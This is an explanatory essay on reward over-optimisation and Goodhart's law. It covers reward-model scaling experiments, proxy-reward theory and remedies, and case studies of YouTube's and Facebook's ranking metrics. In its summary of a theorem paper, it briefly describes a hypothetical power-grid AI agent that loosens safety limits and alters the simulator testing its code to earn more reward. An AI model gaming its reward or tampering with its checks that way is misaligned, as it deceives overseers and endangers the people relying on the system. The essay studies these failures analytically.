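To draw Gans's table for a real assistant, a developer would need to know the true quality of every answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treating its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

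They optimised against the proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by "best-of-n", which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the optimised model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.2 for the best of two, 3.6 for the best of a hundred and 10 for the best of 60,000.

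With d as the square root of this distance, the gold score R followed two curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β how fast the gain erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles both the peak's height and its distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

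β fell smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, as the proxy models grew larger. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies were hardly better than chance. When the language model being optimised had 6 billion parameters, it gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

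Normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the downturn, because the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score if that were the only error. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The gold model is also the main weakness of the experiment. If human raters prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, a gold model trained on their ratings will score the convincing answer higher, and the gold score will keep rising while users are worse off. The curves show only how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues also thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could.

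### What later experiments added

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences, but they can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

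Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the original model is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL distance that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. Training can therefore at best find the best of those 2pM answers, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

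Once K exceeds the natural logarithm of pM, the data provide no more information to guide optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit on K by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that returns to data diminish quickly. A five-hundredfold increase in comparisons raised √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55.

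These results come from choosing or reweighting answers from fixed pools, without training a model on the reward or using human raters. They suggest how a distance limit should grow as data accumulates, but a company would still have to find its own starting value.

### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the true reward increases in a roughly similar direction, both rise at first. When training reaches a face,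 it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

The example of the purchasing assistant with ten minutes to spend also illustrates this. Suppose the true value is now 2 × checking + polishing, and the proxy is checking + 2 × polishing. Starting from nothing, the assistant raises the proxy fastest by adding two minutes of polishing for every minute of checking. It runs out of time at 3.3 minutes of checking and 6.7 of polishing, with a true value of 13.3. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing checking with polishing. When it stops checking altogether, the proxy has risen from 16.7 to 20 and the true value has fallen to 10. The proxy's weights stayed the same throughout, but the true value began to fall only when the time limit forced the assistant to trade one activity for the other.

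Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. As they optimised the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. The drop was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small. A flawed proxy therefore doesn't always cause a downturn, but the percentage depends on how they sampled worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for commercial systems.

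They also derive a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy's reward vector. In the ten-minute example, the angle is about 37 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of movement at first and only 0.71 once time has run out, so the rule stops training at exactly the right point.

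In the experiments, the rule prevented a drop in the true reward every time. But it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. If the developer sets the limit on the angle too low, the guarantee no longer holds. A company might accept that loss of reward for an agent that controls payments, but probably not for one that ranks chairs.

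### Heavy-tailed errors

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how often the reward is wrong by a very large amount.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred while leaving the other answers in proportion. The KL distance is only about 0.08. Suppose also that reward errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/x³ chance of an error larger than x. A one-in-a-million error is then 100, and the shift adds about 1 to the average reward. If the answer starts at one in a trillion instead, the error is 10,000 and raising the answer to once in a hundred adds about 100, while the KL distance rises only to 0.22. If the errors were normal with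 a standard deviation of 1, the two shifts would add about 0.05 and 0.07.

When errors are heavy-tailed, training can raise reward almost without limit while the model stays close to the original. In that case, 99% of the answers stay the same and users get nothing extra. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can raise true utility without limit in their model. They measured the errors of actual reward models and found results consistent with light tails. The danger is therefore greater for other kinds of reward, which might include revenue or views, since a few items can account for a large part of the total.

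El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same question for selection using a proxy that equals the goal plus an independent error. They call the law "weak" if optimising the proxy further doesn't help the goal and "strong" if it harms the goal.

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
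|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal levels off |
| Bounded | Power law (heavy-tailed) | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Goal and proxy become negatively correlated among top scorers |

In the second row, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, which are as likely to fall on a bad item as on a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such cases is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between goal and proxy, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A firm can ignore this rule if its errors are normally distributed, so it should check its largest past errors before relying on a correlation.

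If the distribution of the proxy's errors depends on the goal's value, the outcome can be even worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are thickest where the goal's value is lowest. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose users develop a taste for what they are shown. Each item is a number. After each one, the user says whether the next should be higher or lower, and the recommender adjusts by a step that shrinks over time. The user's current taste is an average of an original preference and all past recommendations. The proxy and the goal both add up satisfaction over 100 rounds, but the proxy gives the original preference ten times its true weight, so it underestimates how much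 the recommendations change the user's taste. They tried 100,000 initial step sizes and found a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and goal. However, the step size with the highest proxy score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best step size.

The size of that gap depends heavily on how the simulation measures satisfaction. A single exact match between an item and the user's taste is worth 100,000, more than the best recommender's total over all 100 rounds, so a few near-perfect matches dominate the scores. The measure also values acquired tastes as much as original ones and doesn't count addiction itself as a harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example isn't compelling evidence about real recommenders. It does show that a company can infer very little about the top candidate from a correlation of 0.8 across all candidates.

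### Remedies during training

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, sorts remedies by what they change. Some make the reward a less crude summary of what people want, some restrain the optimisation, and some update the evaluator as the model changes. Early stopping and distance penalties only restrain the optimisation, so they leave the proxy's flaws in place.

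In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Distance is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. A company that switches from one method to the other therefore can't keep the same distance limit.

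Retraining the reward model on fresh answers improves the proxy. If a developer covers the same total distance in k stages and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four stages. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. According to the survey, the model and its evaluator may also develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

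Developers can also train several reward models and trust an answer less when their scores disagree. This catches errors that only some of the models make, but models trained on the same ratings will share many errors. When Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested such an ensemble on language models in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, it improved the true reward only slightly over the original model.

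Their own method considers every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. It then trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The objective works out, up to constants, as

r × (average proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) × √(drift − (average proxy reward)²)

where drift measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Relative to the proxy reward, the second term has a weight of 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 2.29 when r is 0.4. The less a developer trusts the proxy, the closer the agent stays to the reference.

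Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model. In the traffic test, the proxy is based on vehicle speed, while the true reward is based on commuting time. In every test, the method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises drift but relies on a single proxy, and its true reward was about the same. In the traffic and pandemic tests, they also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations, and their agents generally had higher and steadier average returns.

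The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it optimises worst-case return and the researchers also used worst-case return to choose r. They excluded from the scores any run that entered situations the reference policy had never visited, although they report how often each agent did so. In such situations the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be. ORPO itself improved when they trained its estimate of drift more thoroughly, so some of the benefit comes from measuring drift better. For a company, the method mostly offers protection against bad outcomes, and what the company gives up for that protection depends on a correlation it has to guess.

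### A theorem about extremely capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it. They prove that the number of bits about the designer's true preferences must be at least

D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which it could bring about any one outcome. D is the gap between a chosen safety threshold and the performance of an agent that maximises an arbitrary reward. If the reward contains fewer bits than the formula gives, expected performance falls below the threshold, which is the paper's definition of a catastrophe. In the paper's example, an agent that manages software for a power grid is rewarded for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent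 loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that tests its code.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- the reward is fixed and depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent reaches them;
- the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward;
- the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is bad reveals nothing about similar ones;
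- those values are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach.

For the danger to arise, competently maximising an arbitrary reward must also be far worse than acting at random. Marklund and colleagues consider this plausible because an agent that acts at random isn't competent enough to do much damage.

The independence assumption is the hardest to accept. People who learn that one unsafe chair is bad will expect the next one to be bad too, and a reward model will likewise score both low. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, but p then becomes the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, assuming that either all the outcomes in a group are reachable or none are. But a capable agent would nearly always be able to reach at least one outcome in a group as broad as "the chairs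 arrive and last for years". p would then be close to 1, and the bound could shrink to a few bits.

The amount of information the reward needs also depends on the numbers assumed. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and maximising an arbitrary reward scores 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. Even with p at one in a billion, the reward would need only about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify a single outcome and that the designer must list millions or billions of them. The theorem shows which assumptions would justify expecting catastrophe from any fixed reward based on outcomes, but it doesn't show that they hold for any particular system.

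They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the reward contains, some proxy at some level of optimisation pressure does better than acting without information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The result doesn't give the size of the improvement or the best level of pressure. In Gans's example the best λ is about 0.035, but a developer could find it only by knowing the quality of each output. A company would need to measure quality for at least a sample of outputs, for instance by inspecting some of the chairs a year after delivery.

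## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has changed the measure behind its recommendations several times and publicly explained why. In 2008 it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, according to a 2021 post by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building its recommendation system. Few people watched those videos. YouTube later introduced personalised recommendations, and until 2012 it designed its suggestions and search results to produce views.

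### From clicks to minutes

A click shows only that a title and thumbnail appealed to someone. Goodrow describes a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match, clicks on a promising thumbnail, and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries again and gets another video like it. By the time the fan finds the footage, the site has recorded several views, so a system that counts views treats each misleading thumbnail as a success. In August 2012, YouTube acknowledged that it had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, whether or not people stayed to watch, and gave videos with cleavage thumbnails as an example.

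YouTube switched its suggested videos to watch time in March 2012 and announced the same change for search in October. The new ranking favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%, while YouTube reported that total viewing time rose. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average time per video rose to 3.95 minutes, from 3.39 in January, but that total viewing time fell, which contradicts YouTube's account. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, YouTube said that watch time had kept growing by 50% a year. That growth is weak evidence that viewers were better off, because YouTube was by then optimising for watch time.

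YouTube argued in 2012 that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and added that more watching meant more revenue for its partners. Some creators were already making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that neither change would help, because the ranking depended on what a video added to the whole viewing session.

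### From minutes to stars

Goodrow objects to watch time because he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Viewers may regret a long session. YouTube therefore began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five.

YouTube still used clicks and watch time in 2021, when Goodrow listed them among its signals along with shares, likes and dislikes. The importance of each signal varies by viewer. If someone shares everything, including videos they rate at one star, their shares count for little. When Fortune (2019) asked about new quality metrics, YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned watch time. Goodrow gives no figure for the surveys' effect comparable to the 20% fall in views.

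YouTube also demotes some videos that satisfy viewers. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, Goodrow writes, but the company doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators judge samples of videos, a model trained on those judgements classifies videos across the site, and the system demotes those classed as "borderline". After this began in 2019, US watch time of such videos from recommendations outside viewers' subscriptions fell by 70%.

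YouTube had earlier demoted tabloid-style videos, and the benefit took time to appear, much as it did with Facebook's quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen above the comparison group's after three months. YouTube is still revising what it rewards. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) reports that YouTube's short-video feed will now prioritise "originality".

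### How a few ratings become a reward

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google team dealt with a shortage of user ratings on a large, unnamed recommendation platform. Users answered about 2% of surveys, and only about one in several thousand interactions came with a rating. But the ratings contained information that behaviour didn't. Across more than two million rated interactions, people who finished the same share of an item often differed widely in satisfaction.

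The team trained a model to predict, from a user's history and the details of an item, the probability that the user would give it four or five stars. They applied the prediction to every interaction and multiplied it by the engagement reward. If the probability was below 0.75, they set the reward to zero. In this invented example, minutes watched stand in for the engagement reward:

| Video | Minutes watched | Predicted chance of 4–5 stars | Reward |
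|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.74 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0.76 | 7.6 |
| C | 4 | 0.95 | 3.8 |

With the cut-off, a prediction error of 0.02 determines whether video A receives no reward or about as much as video B. Video C is the most likely to satisfy viewers but receives half as much as B because it is shorter, so engagement still strongly affects the reward. The cut-off was still useful, because when the team multiplied engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction without it, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfying engagement didn't rise significantly.

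In a live test lasting more than a month, five-star ratings rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Dislikes fell by 1.11%, although the satisfaction model used no data on them. These are small but real signs that users preferred the new recommendations. Ratings were too sparse to be the main measure of success, so the team used a second model that also predicted survey answers. By that measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23%. The team suspected that one of its design choices worked better partly because it matched how it had trained the second model. If so, some of the gain came from agreement between the two models rather than from greater user satisfaction.

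### Errors in the ratings

People who enjoyed an item are more likely to answer a survey about it. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in data from a commercial recommender. To correct for it, the paper gives more weight to answers from people who seldom respond.

Suppose a site shows 10,000 surveys to people watching on phones and 10,000 to people watching on televisions. The phone viewers return 100 answers, 40 of them favourable, and the television viewers return 300, 240 of them favourable. Overall, 70% of the answers are favourable. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate lowers the figure to 60%, which is correct if the people who answered are typical of their group. If contented phone viewers answer more often than annoyed ones, the 40% figure for phones is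 too high, and weighting by device won't correct it.

The researchers used many such features to estimate each person's chance of responding. In a live test, the correction reduced unsatisfying engagement overall, and most among people who rarely answer surveys. The correction can't remove bias that the features don't capture. YouTube also checks the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with some survey answers withheld from training, but this can't remove that bias either, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

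Response bias can distort an A/B test too. If a new version annoys some users so much that they ignore the survey, its average rating may go up. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) proposes adjusting for differences between the groups in who responds, and argues that a simple regression may work as well as more elaborate methods for some comparisons.

The wording and timing of a question also affect the answer. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They had also found it hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale. To address this problem, one YouTube survey from 2018 used mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". The cut-off for valued watchtime is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the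 options were worded. A rating can also come too early, because a viewer who has just finished a cooking tutorial doesn't yet know whether the bread will rise.

Even a later survey may miss long-term effects, because viewers can't easily compare their lives with what they would have been under a different ranking. Platforms have tried asking broader questions about satisfaction and well-being, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the effects of ranking changes on the answers are usually too small to detect. Over one to six months, effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations. Ranking could still be harmful, since a 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. According to the workshop paper, one YouTube change was aimed at the 5% of viewers who saw the most "unhealthy" content.

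Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention (whether people keep coming back). Other surveys showed no such correlation, and the organisers knew of no clear public evidence on the question. Platforms also choose their questions strategically, experimenting with wording to find questions whose answers agree with their existing quality measures. They can then use an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. User controls such as "see less like this" also provide evidence, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use them. Cunningham and colleagues still consider better quality measures and wider use of surveys about individual items the most promising near-term options. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, a 2026 paper on video surveys,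 is more cautious. It notes that most methods still rely on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline training.

### Predicting long-term effects from short-term signals

A company could avoid some of these problems by choosing signals according to how well they predict a long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which first circulated in 2019, set out a way to do this. It needs two sets of data. An experiment shows how a change affects several short-term signals, and older records show how those signals relate to the long-term outcome. In the simplest version,

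estimated long-term effect = sum of (effect on each signal × that signal's coefficient in the older records)

Suppose that in a video site's records, each extra hour watched in the first month is associated with 2 more active days over the next year, and each extra high rating with 3 more. If a new ranking adds half an hour and 0.2 high ratings per person, an index with these weights predicts 1.6 more active days per person. The company gets this estimate after a month, and the weights come from the data.

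Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside, one of four sites, and tried to recover them using the other three. With six quarters of data, they came close to the nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller.

Besides a sound experiment, the method needs two assumptions. "Surrogacy" means that among people with the same short-term signals and background, the long-term outcome doesn't depend on which version they received. "Comparability" means that the relationship between the signals and long-term outcomes is the same in the experiment as in the older records. Athey and colleagues use advertising to show how the method can fail. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked were often interested, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advert gets clicks from people who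 aren't interested, so the index wrongly predicts more sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index reduces the error, since people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave.

Surrogacy is the assumption most at risk when a company optimises the signals. Suppose the video site trains its recommender to maximise the index, and the recommender learns to use cliffhangers and autoplay, which add an hour of viewing per person. The index rises by 2 active days. But in the older records, people who watched an extra hour mostly did so because they liked the site, and the hour added by cliffhangers and autoplay may bring nobody back. This is causal Goodhart. Comparability can fail in the same way, and *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) notes that this happens if the intervention changes how the signals relate to the outcome. In the worst case, which *Nonparametric Jackknife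 Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the "surrogate paradox", short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

A company can't detect this from the two datasets alone, because the assumptions can't be tested until long-term results arrive. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched real long-term results in several studies. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) instead pools many past experiments to estimate how a change's short-term effects relate to its long-term effects. This relaxes both assumptions, but it requires at least as many experiments as there are short-term measurements, and usually far more. It also seems likely to fail if a recommender raises the signals in a way that no past experiment tried.

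### AI agents that write the reward

Combining signals by hand is slow, and YouTube has started to give the work to AI agents. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) reports that Google deployed a system of agents at YouTube, running on its Gemini models, mainly to improve the ranking of videos on the page where people watch them. The agents can change the ranking model's reward, architecture and training method.

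An "offline agent" runs every five minutes to propose changes and test them on logged data. When it works on the reward, it queries the logs for patterns, such as whether shared videos get longer viewing times, and then writes new reward code. It considers about a hundred signals and combinations, including watch time, survey answers and retention. It can't compare rewards by how well a model learns to predict them, because a reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that includes satisfaction. So it relies on other proxies, such as how well the model's predictions correlate with long watches.

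Once a day, an "online agent" ranks the candidates, puts the best into live experiments, and ends the unpromising ones. It judges them by the team's "north star" business metrics. Both agents read a shared journal of past results, which helps the offline agent avoid ideas that looked good on logged data but failed with real users. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

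The agents' new reward function multiplies the old one by a factor based on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The published code does not show the variables. The team also let the agents tune four numbers in an existing reward using only live results. In two weeks, the agents found settings that improved both north star metrics, which engineers had failed to do over several months.

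| Change to the reward | Gain in YouTube-wide metric (95% interval) | Gain in metric for that part of the site (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New reward function | 0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | 0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuning four numbers | 0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

The agents' gains are small in percentage terms, but on average they beat 64% of YouTube's manual launches from the previous six months on the site-wide metric and 73% on the local one.

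The search moves the proxy problem to the metrics used to judge the agents. It does make one part of the problem easier, since a reward that looks good in the logs but lowers the north star metrics will fail a live test. But Wang and colleagues describe the ultimate goal as long-term user satisfaction and the measures as business metrics, which they don't name, so readers can't tell how closely the two agree. If the metrics miss something viewers care about, faster search will find more ways to sacrifice it.

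The offline filter also limits which rewards reach a live test. A reward that favored shorter videos that satisfied viewers might correlate poorly with long watches, so the online agent might never try it.

Faster search also increases regressional error. The agents run around a hundred experiments a week, while engineers run at most about ten. If a hundred useless changes went live, each measured as precisely as the new reward function, chance alone would make the best one appear to raise the site-wide metric by about 0.04%, which is close to the reported 0.05%. The same effect on the local metric would be only about 0.06%, so the 0.17% gain there is much more convincing.

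YouTube could measure how much of the winning experiments' gains is still due to luck by repeating them on new viewers. To find out whether the metrics themselves have drifted from what viewers want, it would need evidence that the agents can't use. For example, it could keep some viewers on the old reward for a year and then ask both groups survey questions not used in the search.

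## Facebook and X: ranking posts by a weighted sum of reactions

YouTube surveys viewers about a video. Facebook set itself a vaguer goal in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. To rank posts by this goal, Facebook created a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

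*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. A team that studied the decline never found the cause.

### Thirty points for a comment

A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare with no text added, earned five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned thirty, and a comment of about five words could be significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word insult could therefore earn 9 points, as many as nine likes that counted in full. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, takes these details from an internal note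 of December 2017. (The note gives 15 points for replying to an event invitation, where Hagey and Horwitz report 30.)

Facebook had a little over a month to choose the weights. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also predicted how many more original posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments, based on experiments that had given some people this extra feedback.

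All this evidence concerns the people who exchange the feedback. A ranking system also has to choose posts for everyone else, and a long comment thread may not benefit someone who scrolls past it. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. As a result, congratulations and insults each earned thirty points.

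The change helped the business at first. In tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. By early 2019, according to Metz, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

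### How publishers and parties responded

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and articles about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

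Peretti had his own reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The pattern also held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher warned in a memo that some publishers would choose profit even if it harmed their audience.

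Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. This evidence is weaker than the click analysis, because parties that post more negative content have a motive to blame the algorithm rather than themselves. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics, but that rise began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain all of it.

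If the parties were telling the truth, this is a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Facebook gave them a new reason to attack each other, and the attacks changed the supply of posts. An ordinary A/B test would miss most of this damage because users with the old ranking and users with the new one see posts from the same parties. If a party becomes more negative, both groups see its more negative posts.

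Employees proposed several fixes, including one that targeted "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that promoted a post if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced the role of downstream MSI for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed less false content. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to her memo, he said Facebook wouldn't launch the change if it came with "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

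An angry comment counts towards MSI as much as a kind one, so a change that prevents angry comments tends to lower MSI even if users are better off. Zuckerberg's condition therefore made the proxy hard to fix, because he judged fixes by their effect on MSI.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a data scientist at Facebook discovered in 2019 that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. A post cut from a billion to half a billion still scored about a million times the average, so it stayed at the top.

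Facebook's replies mostly concerned how much blame it deserved. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the internal researchers had made a narrower claim about what publishers and parties were posting. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because earlier rankings had also used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested three strengths of it before launch.

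### The angry reaction

Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like because choosing one took an extra step, which suggested the post had made a stronger impression. It also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to use, so the weight partly reflected its wish to promote emoji reactions. Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, even though each click would lead Facebook to show them more of it.

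In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The weight came down slowly:

| When | Weight of an angry reaction (a like is 1) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

In 2019, employees proposed treating anger differently from the other reactions, but Facebook rejected the idea at the last minute. Staff considered public relations as well as the science when choosing the final weight. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which they asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

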